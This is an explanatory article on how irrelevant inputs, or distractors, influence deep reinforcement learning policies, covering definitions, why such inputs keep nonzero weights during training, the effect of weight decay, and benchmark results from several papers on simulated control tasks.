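# How irrelevant inputs influence policies trained by deep reinforcement learning

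## What is an irrelevant input, and what does it mean for a policy to depend on one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field's key concepts, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually a list of numbers such as joint angles, speeds or pixel values, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the agent receives a numerical reward. One complete run of this loop is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

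The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, the policy network, that outputs a probability distribution over actions. When the actions form a short list, the last layer computes one score per action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Many algorithms also train a second network, the value network or critic, which estimates the return that will follow from a given situation. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weights of both networks so that actions that led to a higher return become more probable. During evaluation, the weights stay fixed and the researcher only records the return.

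Nothing in this loop indicates which numbers matter. Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot that has to make pancakes while it receives data on floor cleanliness, the carbon dioxide level in each room, the contents of the fridge and the inhabitants' moods. An engineer who knew which inputs were useless could remove them by hand. Otherwise the network has to learn from reward alone to ignore them.

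### The definition, and why an optimal policy can ignore such an input

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, split the state s into a relevant part x_rel and an irrelevant part x_irr. Two equations define the split, with a for the action and a prime for the next time step:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(x_rel′ | x_rel, a) · P(x_irr′ | x_irr, a)

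r(s, a) = r(x_rel, a)

In the first equation, x_irr does not affect how x_rel changes over time, and in the second, it does not affect the reward. For the pancake robot, x_rel would hold the position of the pan and the state of the batter, and x_irr would hold the cleanliness of the bedroom floor.

An input can be relevant even if it doesn't affect the reward directly. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives an example in which only one of two variables affects the reward directly, but the other affects that variable's next value, so the agent needs both. If the robot's reward depends only on how brown the pancake is, the height of the flame still belongs in x_rel because it affects how quickly the pancake browns.

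That an optimal policy can do without x_irr follows in a few lines. Suppose first that the agent faces a smaller problem made of x_rel alone, and let U(x_rel) be the best expected return from each relevant state. U satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

U(x_rel) = max over a of [ r(x_rel, a) + γ Σ P(x_rel′ | x_rel, a) U(x_rel′) ]

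The same U, whatever the value of x_irr, also solves the Bellman equation for the full problem. The sum on the right now runs over x_irr′ as well, but U doesn't vary with x_irr′, and the probabilities of all the values of x_irr′ add up to 1, so the equation reduces to the old one. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so U gives the best return that any policy can reach, including policies that use x_irr. An agent that picks its best action from x_rel alone therefore achieves this return.

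This is a special case of a theorem in Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Under that theorem, if discarding information preserves the rewards and the one-step transitions, the best policy for the reduced problem is also optimal in the original. The conditions can be loosened slightly to allow variables outside the agent's control that affect the reward only through a separate added term, a case covered in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the robot's owner pays a bonus on sunny days whatever the robot does, the weather changes the return but not what the robot should do.

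### Four kinds of irrelevant input

The simplest kind of irrelevant input is independent noise, such as static from a badly tuned radio in the robot's kitchen. Researchers imitate it by appending random numbers to the observation. Grooten and colleagues draw new numbers from a normal distribution at every step. In their most extreme setting, 99% of the inputs are noise, so the observation for HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, grows from 17 numbers to 1,700. Researchers call the inputs they add for such tests distractors.

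Other irrelevant inputs change when the agent acts. The robot's shadow slides across the counter whenever its arm moves, but the shadow doesn't affect the pancake. In Senapati and Hanna's experiments, 20 of the 40 distractors are controllable in this way. Each is a fixed linear function of the action, x = Wa + b, with W and b drawn at random once per experiment. Such an input is perfectly predictable from the action but still useless. Other controllable inputs are unpredictable. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, describes test environments in which a designated action refreshes part of the image with random content, so the agent controls when the image changes but not what appears.

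Definitions of irrelevance differ over inputs that the agent can change but that don't matter to its task. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) counts factors as irrelevant only if they evolve independently of the agent's actions. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) keeps every variable that the agent can change, because a later task may need it. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this keeps too much for a single task, since many tasks require control over only one or a few variables. Senapati and Hanna's wider definition of irrelevance suits this question better, because a robot's movements change many things that have nothing to do with its job.

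Some irrelevant inputs are correlated with the task state. A robot with a thermometer in a pot of water learns nothing more from steam on the kitchen window, but the steam and the water's temperature rise and fall together in its training data. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) argue in *Discovering What You Can Control* that when distractors share hidden causes with the true state, passively collected data cannot identify which inputs the agent controls.

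Strictly speaking, the steam violates the first equation above, because its next value depends on the temperature of the water, which is in x_rel. The proof still holds, since x_irr can depend on x_rel as long as it doesn't affect the reward or the evolution of x_rel. But the proof does require the agent to observe x_rel. Without the thermometer, the steam would be useful evidence of the water's temperature. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, make the same point with a duplicated sensor. Either copy is irrelevant as long as the other is present, but removing both would lose relevant information. So whether an input is irrelevant always depends on what else the agent observes.

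An input may also hardly vary during training. If the robot trains in one kitchen, the colour of the walls never changes. This depends more on the training data than on the input, and it can also be true of a noisy or controllable input. The relevant property is coverage, which is how much of an input's possible range the agent met in training, in combination with the task states. Senapati and Hanna's noise inputs are both noisy and limited in coverage. Each fluctuates at every step, but around a centre that stays the same for the whole training run, so the agent meets many values in a narrow band and may meet none outside it.

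### Two things that look similar

An irrelevant input is separate from the useful inputs, unlike measurement error, which adds noise to them. Grooten and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. If the sun is right beside a traffic sign, the car cannot read the sign, but it would do worse if it ignored that signal altogether. If the car passes a bright billboard, it can ignore the billboard completely. In symbols, the agent receives x_rel + noise in the first case and the pair (x_rel, noise) in the second.

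An input can be relevant even if the agent cannot influence it. Drivers need to see traffic lights, for example, even though they cannot change them. Some methods of sorting inputs get this wrong. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* discards variables that the agent cannot change and that do not alter the effect of its actions on anything else. It would therefore discard a traffic light that has no effect on how the car moves and matters only because running a red light reduces the reward. For this reason, the method's guarantee excludes tasks whose reward depends on such a variable.

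Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested the same confusion directly. In his small synthetic environments, a patch of the image turns on or off at random, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch. He trained networks to compress the image using four objectives that involve prediction or control but no reward, then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the patch's state from the result. In the main environment, the classifier's accuracy was 0.51 to 0.52, close to chance. When the training objective included the reward, accuracy was 1.00, and the network dropped the truly irrelevant features. Pendharkar presents this as proof that the failure can occur and doesn't estimate how often it does. That is reason enough to define irrelevance by reward and task dynamics rather than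 by predictability or control.

### Weight, dependence and loss of return

A policy depends on an irrelevant input if changing that input, with everything else held fixed, changes the action probabilities. This is easy to confuse with the network having nonzero weights on the input, or with the input lowering the agent's return. The input can lower a trained policy's return only if the policy depends on it, which requires some nonzero weights on the input. But a network can have nonzero weights on an input without the policy depending on it, and the policy can depend on it without getting a lower return.

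A toy case makes this exact. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Going right earns a reward of 1 when x is +1, going left earns 1 when x is −1, and a wrong choice earns nothing. An irrelevant input d comes with x. The policy network computes the score 2x + ud for right and −2x + vd for left, where u and v are its weights on d. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so

P(right) = σ(4x + (u − v)d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

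If u and v are both 5, the weights on d are larger than those on x, but they cancel, so the policy does not depend on d. In deeper networks, this can happen in more ways, for instance when two hidden units pass on opposite amounts of the same input. A large weight on an input therefore suggests that the policy may depend on it, but does not prove that it does.

Now suppose u is 1, v is 0, and d stays between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout training. The policy depends on d, since the probability of the correct action moves between 0.980 and 0.984 as d changes. The average return is 0.982, and it would be the same to three decimal places with no weight on d. If d later sticks at −8, the agent goes left almost every time, whatever x is, and its return drops to about 0.51, roughly what choosing at random would earn, even though the weights haven't changed. Both the policy and the values the input takes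 determine whether dependence lowers the return.

When two actions are equally good, a policy can also depend on an irrelevant input without reducing its expected return, whatever the input's value. If two routes to the fridge are the same length, a robot that goes left when the radio is on and right when it is off still acts optimally.

Jong and Stone found a tie of this kind in a small example with two state variables, X and Y. When X is 1, one value of Y makes both actions worth 3, and the other makes them worth 0 and 1. An agent can therefore act optimally by always taking the second action, whatever Y is. But in one run of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the worth of each action, the estimates for the tied actions were 3.00 and 2.60, so an agent that followed them would switch actions according to Y. Y does affect the reward here, so it is irrelevant only in Jong and Stone's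 weaker sense that some optimal policy ignores it. They argue that this is quite common in practice, because learning usually stops once the agent has found a good policy, well before all its estimates are accurate.

The optimality proof has the same gap, because it shows that some optimal policy ignores x_irr but doesn't rule out others that depend on it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), which studies agents that learn a set of skills without any reward, closes the gap with an assumption. It proves that using a noise input cannot improve the training objective, then assumes that the agent has, among equally good policies, the one whose actions carry the least information about the state. In the paper's experiments, the policies ignored the noise without any such constraint, so dependence is not inevitable even when equally good policies could use the noise.

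### Why the training score does not reveal it

An irrelevant input influences a policy silently when the influence does not show in the score people normally watch, which is the average return over the observations that occurred. This score does not compare what the agent did with what it would have done given a different value of d, and in the toy case above it is 0.982 either way.

Separate test episodes help only if their irrelevant inputs differ from those in training. For the algorithms SAC and TD3, Senapati and Hanna ran 50 test episodes after each training episode, with newly drawn centres for the noise and new values of W and b. For their third algorithm, PPO, they recorded the return of the training episodes themselves, which doesn't measure how the policy would act if the distractors behaved differently.

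Even a low test score is ambiguous, since the agent may have learned the task badly. In Senapati and Hanna's experiments, full-observation agents, which received both relevant and irrelevant inputs, scored consistently worse on average than oracle agents, which received only the relevant ones. That gap reflects both slower learning and any dependence that remained at the end. The researchers could measure it only because they had added the distractors themselves and so knew which inputs to withhold from the oracle, whereas the engineer with the pancake robot doesn't know which inputs are irrelevant.

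## Why does an irrelevant input end up with nonzero weight?

A policy network usually starts training with small random weights on all its inputs, including the irrelevant ones. Gradient descent only adjusts these weights, moving them at each step in the direction that improves the objective on the latest data. The weight on an irrelevant input therefore reaches zero only if the updates move it there and training lasts long enough.

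The size of that push has a simple form. As Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, point out, the gradient for a unit in the first layer is the observation multiplied by a single number. Call that number δ. It measures how much the objective would change if the unit's total input rose slightly. For an irrelevant input d, the average push on its weight is then

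average of δ·d = covariance of δ and d + (average of δ) × (average of d)

If both terms are zero, the weight keeps its initial value. The covariance is nonzero if d is correlated with something useful, or appears correlated with it in a small batch of data. The second term is nonzero if d has a nonzero average and the network's output is still too high or too low overall. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every observation has no such weight, so what it learns at one value of d doesn't carry over to another.

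### Weights that take a long time to fade

Senapati and Hanna worked out the second term exactly in a small regression problem. They chose regression because training a critic amounts to solving a series of regression problems. The target is Y = mX + c, where X follows a standard normal distribution. The irrelevant input D is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of Y. The model is linear, w0 + w1X + w2D, so the correct value of w2 is zero. To rule out chance, they calculated the average update over unlimited data.

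For an oracle model without D, a step of size η gives

w0 ← (1 − η)w0 + ηc

w1 ← (1 − η)w1 + ηm

Both errors shrink by the same factor, 1 − η, at every step. When the model includes D, the update for w1 stays the same, but the other two become

w0 ← (1 − η)w0 − (η/2)w2 + ηc

w2 ← (1 − η/3)w2 − (η/2)w0 + (η/2)c

The 1/2 is the average of D, and the 1/3 is the average of D². Now w0 and w2 affect each other. While w0 is below c, the predictions are too low on average, and raising w2 helps because D is never negative. So w2 absorbs part of a constant that belongs in w0, even if w2 starts at zero.

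The weight does reach zero in the limit, as Senapati and Hanna note, though by a less direct route. How long this takes follows from some arithmetic that goes beyond their paper. Each step multiplies the pair of errors (w0 − c, w2) by I − ηM, where I is the identity matrix and

M = [[1, 1/2], [1/2, 1/3]]

The eigenvalues of M are the rates at which two combinations of the errors shrink. They are about 1.27 and 0.066, compared with 1 for the oracle model, so one combination shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without the distractor. At the step size of 0.01 that Senapati and Hanna used in their simulations, it takes about 1,050 steps to halve, compared with 69 for the oracle model's error. In this slow combination, w0 is too high and w2 is too low (or the reverse), so the two errors partly cancel when D is between 0 and 1. Correcting them barely reduces the loss, so the gradient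 is small.

Suppose c is 1 and both weights start at zero. By the same arithmetic, w2 rises to about 0.34 after roughly 250 steps. It is still 0.22 after 1,000 steps and 0.016 after 5,000, long after the oracle model has learned c almost perfectly. A real critic is likely to do worse, because the returns it must predict rise as the policy improves. Each rise acts like a change in c and pushes w2 away from zero again.

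These numbers depend on the distribution of D. If D had the same spread but an average of zero, a weight that started at zero would stay there, and a nonzero starting weight would fade 12 times more slowly than in the oracle model. If D had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the slow combination would fade about 200 times more slowly than in the oracle model. The noise inputs in Senapati and Hanna's control experiments are broadly like this, since they have fixed centres.

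### An input that never varies

If an input never varies during training, like the colour of the walls in a robot's only training kitchen, its weight may never shrink.

Suppose the target is always 2, the model is w0 + w2·d, and d equals 1 in every training example. Both weights start at 0. The gradient is the same for both, because the derivative of the prediction is 1 with respect to w0 and d, also 1, with respect to w2:

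w0 ← w0 − η(w0 + w2 − 2)

w2 ← w2 − η(w0 + w2 − 2)

The weights therefore grow at the same rate until they sum to 2, and gradient descent stops at w0 = w2 = 1. The training error is then zero. But the model predicts 1 when d is 0 and 4 when d is 3, although the right answer is 2 in both cases.

More training doesn't help, since the gradient is zero at every pair of weights that add up to 2. The pair that gradient descent reaches depends on where it started, because the difference between the two weights never changes. If w0 starts at 0.3 and w2 at −0.5, they end at 1.4 and 0.6. The value of the constant also matters. If d is always 3 and both weights start at zero, the bias ends at 0.2 and the weight on d at 0.6, so d supplies 1.8 of the 2. If d is always 0, the gradient for its weight is always zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value throughout training.

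This is a simple case of a general result about least-squares regression. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) explains that if many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting with all weights at zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, weights of 1 and 1 give a sum of squares of 2, while weights of 2 and 0 give 4, so gradient descent splits the weight equally between the bias and the useless input.

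The same ambiguity arises in a policy network. If turning left is usually the better choice, the network needs a constant term that favours left, which can come from its bias or from any input that never changes.

### Correlated inputs share the credit

An irrelevant input that varies can also gain weight if it varies together with a relevant one. In the earlier robot example, let x be the temperature from the thermometer in the pot and s the amount of steam on the window, both scaled to have mean zero and variance 1, and suppose the target is mx. If s equals x in all the training data, the two weights receive identical gradients. If both start at zero, each ends at m/2, and the model fits the data perfectly.

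If the correlation is high but imperfect, x alone gives the best fit, so the weight on s eventually goes to zero, but it first rises and then fades slowly. With correlation ρ, the covariance matrix of the two inputs has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.95, the weight on s climbs to about 0.44m. The remaining error then shrinks at 0.05 times the rate at which a model given only x would learn.

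Song and colleagues analysed exact copies in a control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state evolves linearly, the cost is quadratic and the best policy is a linear function of the state. The agent sees only two transformed copies of the state. One has 100 numbers and is transformed the same way in every level. The other has 1,000 numbers, and its transformation changes from level to level. Only the first copy is useful in a new level, but in a single training level, a policy that weights the first copy by α and the second by 1 − α is optimal for every α.

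For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the second component, so a policy with random starting weights must do worse in new levels than in training. In the full problem, they found that this performance gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the second copy. Adding more linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can. So an input's final weights depend partly on the path that training takes.

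They also found credit sharing in a real game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earned reward for moving to the right. Maps of the pixels that affected the policy highlighted the timer and scoreboard, whose values rise as the level progresses, and background objects such as clouds, which scroll as Sonic advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This gain of about 10% means the scoreboard explains only a small part of the gap between training and test scores.

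When the output is a probability, as in a policy, an irrelevant input can lose its influence even more slowly than in regression. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) studies classifiers with one input that predicts the label perfectly and another, spurious input that agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training examples. Gradient descent pushes the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1, so the spurious input gains some weight whenever p is above one half. In the paper's example, gradient descent approaches the ideal classifier, which ignores the spurious input, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the useful one can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the ratio.

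### Chance correlations in finite batches

An input can have an average of zero, vary widely and be independent of everything else, and still gain weight, because the algorithm updates the weights using a gradient estimated from a batch of data, not the true average gradient.

The earlier toy task, in which right is the correct action when x is +1 and left when x is −1, shows how this happens. Let the policy go right with probability P = σ(ax + wd), with σ as before, a as the weight on x and w as the weight on the irrelevant input d. A standard policy-gradient algorithm estimates the gradient for w by averaging

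g = (R − b)(A − P)d

over the batch. R is the reward, b is the average reward, and A is 1 if the agent went right and 0 if it went left. If w is zero, neither the action nor the reward depends on d. The expected value of g is then the expected value of (R − b)(A − P) times the expected value of d, which is zero. But for a batch of n independent samples, the average of g has a standard deviation of

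(standard deviation of g) / √n

Each update therefore moves w a little in a random direction.

At the start of training, when the useful weight a and the useless weight w are both 0 and the agent chooses at random, every sample adds 0.25 to the gradient for a. If d is randomly +1 or −1, each sample adds 0.25 or −0.25 to the gradient for w with equal probability. Averaged over a batch of 100, the gradient is 0.25 for a and typically about 0.025 in magnitude for w.

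One irrelevant input does little harm, but many together can affect the policy more than the useful input does. If the toy task had 1,683 noise inputs, like the most extreme version of HalfCheetah mentioned earlier, then after one update on a batch of 100, their combined effect on the policy's score would typically be about four times that of x. More data reduces the problem, because the useful gradient always points the same way while the noise partly cancels out. While the policy is still close to random, noise and signal contribute equally after about 1,700 samples, and the noise falls to a tenth of the signal after about 170,000.

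Something also has to remove the weight that has already accumulated. Once w is nonzero, the policy sometimes makes a mistake because of d, so a smaller w earns a higher return. For small w and positive a, the expected gradient is approximately

σ″(a) · E[d²] · w

where E[d²] is the average of d² and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. It is negative, so it pulls w back towards zero. But the pull is zero when a is 0, strongest at a ≈ 1.3, where σ″ is −0.096, and already down to −0.017 when a is 4. Beyond that, it shrinks by a factor of nearly e (about 2.7) each time a grows by 1. A nearly deterministic policy almost never makes a mistake because of d, so it gets almost no signal to stop depending on it.

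The earlier toy policy has a = 4, w = 1 and d between −0.1 and 0.1. If d is uniform over that range and the step size is 0.01, w would need about 1.2 million updates to halve, even if a stayed at 4. The random error in the gradient from a single batch of 100 is about 13 times as large as the pull toward zero. In practice, w stays close to whatever value it had when the policy became confident.

Supervised learning on randomly sampled labels has less of this problem. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier whose labels are drawn at random with probability σ(x·w*), where w* is the true weight vector and has length 1. The expected pull toward zero on an irrelevant weight w_j is w_j times the average slope of σ. In the paper's setting, that average stays around 0.2 because the correct label is uncertain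 for most examples. If a policy has one clearly best action in every situation, nothing keeps the average slope from falling toward zero.

A chance correlation never averages out if training keeps reusing the same data. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes an example in which a robot learned to lift a block. The robot's reward came from a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish the robot's episodes from a fixed set of expert demonstrations. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, the standard discriminators used the positions of those blocks to recognise the demonstrations. The researchers then started the robot's training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the two. One of the standard methods then did much better.

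### How many examples it takes to ignore an input

The most important result on this question comes from supervised learning. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares two penalties on large weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Ng proved that for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so doubling the number of useless inputs adds a roughly constant number of examples.

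For a large class of other algorithms, those that are rotationally invariant, the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. An algorithm is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to all the inputs, in training and in testing, doesn't change its predictions. A rotation makes each new input a mixture of the old ones, so such an algorithm does exactly as well on a problem with one relevant input as on a rotated version in which the relevant quantity is a mixture of all the inputs. With k inputs, learning some of those mixtures to an error rate of ε takes on the order of k/ε examples. Some problems with only one relevant input therefore take just as many, even though the correct label depends only on whether that input exceeds a threshold.

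Ng tested both penalties on simulated data with 100 training examples, one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs in total. As the number of inputs grew, the error rate stayed very low with the L1 penalty but rapidly approached 0.5 with the L2 penalty, which is no better than guessing.

*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives conditions under which neural networks are in the second class. The first layer must be fully connected, start with weights that are zero or drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction, and be trained with plain gradient descent. The later layers may use the data only through the first layer's outputs.

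Ng's lower bound is a worst case, and it matters most when there are fewer examples than inputs, which is rare in reinforcement learning. Ghosh and colleagues show that rotationally invariant algorithms can still do worse than others when examples are plentiful. With n examples and k inputs, of which s are relevant, the excess error of any rotationally invariant algorithm is at least of order (k − 1)/n. A simple algorithm that replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers can reach s·log(k)/n. The gap exists because the labels are random. If ordinary logistic regression were trained on the true probabilities instead, it would recover the exact weights as soon as it had more examples than inputs. A policy-gradient agent also learns from noisy data, since it observes sampled actions and rewards but never the true value of each action.

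Warmuth and colleagues tested the prediction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels to each picture. The accuracy of an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 256 units fell from 85% to 71%, and the network's weights on the random pixels were almost as large as those on the real ones. Accuracy stayed at 85% for a network in which each first-layer weight was the product of two numbers.

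These theorems don't cover Adam, the optimiser that most deep reinforcement learning uses, because it scales the step for each weight separately and so isn't rotationally invariant. Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam and a related method, Adagrad, tend to learn the noise first, whereas plain gradient descent learns the signal and the noise at the same rate. The toy task suggests that this happens because Adam's first step is about the same size for every weight, however small its gradient. A useless weight whose gradient is a tenth of the useful one's therefore moves about as far on that step.

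### What weight decay does and does not fix

The usual remedy for unwanted weights is weight decay, which subtracts a small fraction λη of each weight at every step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. How well it works depends on why the weight is nonzero, as further arithmetic on the examples above shows.

Weight decay works best on weights left over from chance correlations in a policy that has since become confident. By then the reward gradient has nearly vanished, but the decay still shrinks the weights. In the toy policy, with λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the irrelevant weight w halves about every 69,000 updates instead of every 1.2 million. The useful weight settles at about 5.2 instead of shrinking to zero, because the reward gradient grows again as the policy becomes less confident. At that weight, the agent still chooses correctly 99.5% of the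 time.

This depends on new data continuing to arrive. In Ng's experiment, the L2 penalty failed even though he chose its strength using held-out examples. With only 100 examples, the chance correlations stay in the data, and a penalty strong enough to remove hundreds of useless weights also removes most of the useful one.

In Senapati and Hanna's regression, weight decay makes the slowly fading weight on D fade only a little faster. With λ = 0.01, the slow eigenvalue rises from 0.066 to 0.076. If the decay also applies to the bias w0, the weight on D settles at about 0.05c instead of going to zero, because splitting the constant between two weights makes the sum of squares smaller. If the bias is exempt, the weight on D does go to zero. Senapati and Hanna's own remedy is a learned multiplier on each input.

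Exempting the bias from weight decay also matters when an input never varies. If decay applies to both w2 and the bias, they stay equal, each just under 1, and the model still gives wrong answers at new values of d. If decay applies only to w2, the bias gradually takes over the constant part of the output, and w2 halves about every 14,000 steps when λ and the step size are both 0.01. In a network with hidden layers, exempting the biases may not be enough, because the constant can also reach the output through weights that do decay.

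Weight decay is least useful against correlated inputs. If two inputs are exact copies of the same signal, an L2 penalty is smallest when their weights are equal, so it preserves the equal split that gradient descent produces. An L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, and if the irrelevant copy is three times as large, the penalty is smallest when the model relies on that copy alone. In *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, Zou lists highly correlated inputs among the situations in which the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) can give unsatisfactory results. Song and colleagues note that penalizing only the first-layer weights on the irrelevant part of the observation would trivially solve their problem, but this requires knowing which part is irrelevant.

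## How much do useless inputs slow learning and lower scores?

Researchers measure the harm from useless inputs by adding distractors to a simulated task, then comparing an agent that receives every input with an oracle agent that receives only the useful ones. The harm varies widely. In experiments that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, 50 distractors had no effect on one agent but kept another from learning almost anything.

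The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and machines, and their returns range from 0 to 1,000. In walker_walk, a two-legged figure has to walk; in cheetah_run, a body has to run fast; and in reacher_hard, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a small target. The agents learned with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that trains a policy network and a critic on stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. Each run lasted 300,000 steps. The table shows the average final return over five runs with different random seeds and 10 evaluation episodes per run, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

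| Task | Useful inputs | Oracle agent | 6 distractors | 50 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk | 24 | 785 ± 128 | 857 ± 139 | 902 ± 26 | 414 ± 144 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 472 ± 35 | 508 ± 39 | 113 ± 34 | 63 ± 12 |
| reacher_hard | 6 | 925 ± 75 | 748 ± 125 | 12 ± 7 | 8 ± 4 |

Six distractors did no measurable harm on walker_walk or cheetah_run, though they may have lowered the return on reacher_hard by about a fifth. With 50, the agent earned only a quarter of the oracle's return on cheetah_run and almost none of it on reacher_hard. On walker_walk, the agents with 6 and 50 distractors scored higher on average than the oracle, probably by luck, since useless inputs are unlikely to have helped them. With only five runs, only the large differences in the table are reliable.

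On three other tasks, Liu and colleagues tested the agents only with 50 distractors. On cartpole_swingup, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the full-observation agent scored 725 and the oracle scored 821. On finger_spin, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, the full-observation agent scored 365 and the oracle scored 775. Both agents scored close to zero on hopper_hop, so those scores don't measure the effect of distractors.

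The kind of distractor changes along with the number. The set of six contains only slowly wandering random signals and oscillations. In the larger sets, more than half of the distractors imitate the scale, variance and rhythm of real inputs. Others rise over an episode regardless of what the agent does, just as reward typically rises. A critic can easily attribute part of a rising return to such an input, as happened with the scoreboard in *Sonic*. The collapse between 6 and 50 distractors could therefore come from the new kinds of distractor as well as from the larger number.

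### The ratio of distractors to useful inputs

Liu and colleagues argue that the number of distractors per useful input predicts failure better than the number of distractors alone. The walker has 24 useful inputs and coped with 50 distractors, while the reacher has only 6 and did not. To study this further, they trained agents on the three tasks in the table with 6, 24, 50, 100 and 150 distractors, using three runs for each combination. For the cases with at least as many distractors as useful inputs, they fitted a power law:

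return ÷ oracle return ∝ (distractors ÷ useful inputs)^−1.71

The exponent determines how much the relative return falls as the ratio of distractors to useful inputs grows. Suppose the cheetah, with its 17 useful inputs, goes from 34 distractors to 68. The ratio doubles from 2 to 4, so under the fit the relative return falls to 2^−1.71, or about 0.31, of its earlier value. An agent that reached 40% of the oracle's return would then reach about 12%. A tenfold increase in the ratio would cut the relative return to about 2% of its earlier value.

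The exponent's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.08 to 2.23, so doubling the ratio could reduce relative return to anywhere from 47% to 21% of its earlier value. The fit uses 13 points from three tasks and explains 73% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Liu and colleagues present the fit as a description of these points and don't claim that the exponent is universal.

The paper's results on tasks outside the fit show why that caution is necessary. By its calculation, the fitted curve falls to half the oracle's return at about 1.7 distractors per useful input. Extending the curve to cartpole_swingup, which had 10 distractors per useful input, gives about 2% of the oracle's return, but the agent earned 88%. On finger_spin, the curve gives about 7%, and the agent earned 47%.

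Liu and colleagues also estimate where the agents collapse. They report that the return fell below half its six-distractor level at ratios of 4.2 on walker_walk, 2.9 on cheetah_run and 8.3 on reacher_hard. But these are the first ratios in the table at which the return was below half (100/24, 50/17 and 50/6), so the true halfway points must be lower. In the larger experiment, the reacher had already collapsed with 24 distractors, a ratio of 4.

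### Twelve tasks and three algorithms

Senapati and Hanna tested more tasks and trained for longer, but tried only one number of distractors, 40. They ran each method with 10 seeds on each of 12 Control Suite tasks. SAC trained for 1 million steps, as did TD3, a similar algorithm without SAC's bonus for varied actions. PPO, which learns only from episodes produced by its current policy, trained for 3 million.

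To combine the tasks, they rescaled each task's returns so that the lowest return by any method was 0 and the highest was 1, then averaged over the 12 tasks. With all three algorithms, the full-observation agent stayed below the oracle. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' that the harm is general, because it covers 12 tasks and three algorithms. It is less useful for judging the size of the harm in any particular case, because the average combines tasks with different proportions of distractors. Forty distractors amount to 1.7 per useful input on walker_walk and 6.7 on reacher_hard.

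How much distractors lower scores can depend heavily on the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues repeated their 100-distractor test with TD3, the full-observation agent scored 142 on walker_walk against the oracle's 781, a loss of 82%, compared with 47% for SAC. On cheetah_run, the two algorithms did about equally badly. They suggest that SAC's bonus for varied actions makes it more robust to distractors, but two tasks are too few to show this, and the algorithms differ in other ways.

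### Earlier tests with pure noise

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues tested agents with useless inputs earlier, in *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of toy environments in which a researcher can adjust one source of difficulty at a time. In one environment, the agent moves an object to a target point and earns reward for the distance it covers towards the target. Only two dimensions of the space count towards the reward, and the agent performed worse when the researchers added others that didn't. However, each added dimension also came with its own action, so the agent had to deal with useless actions as well as useless inputs.

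Rajan and colleagues note that useless features also burden agents that learn with a table. A useless variable with eight possible values makes the table eight times as long, and the agent has to learn each entry separately.

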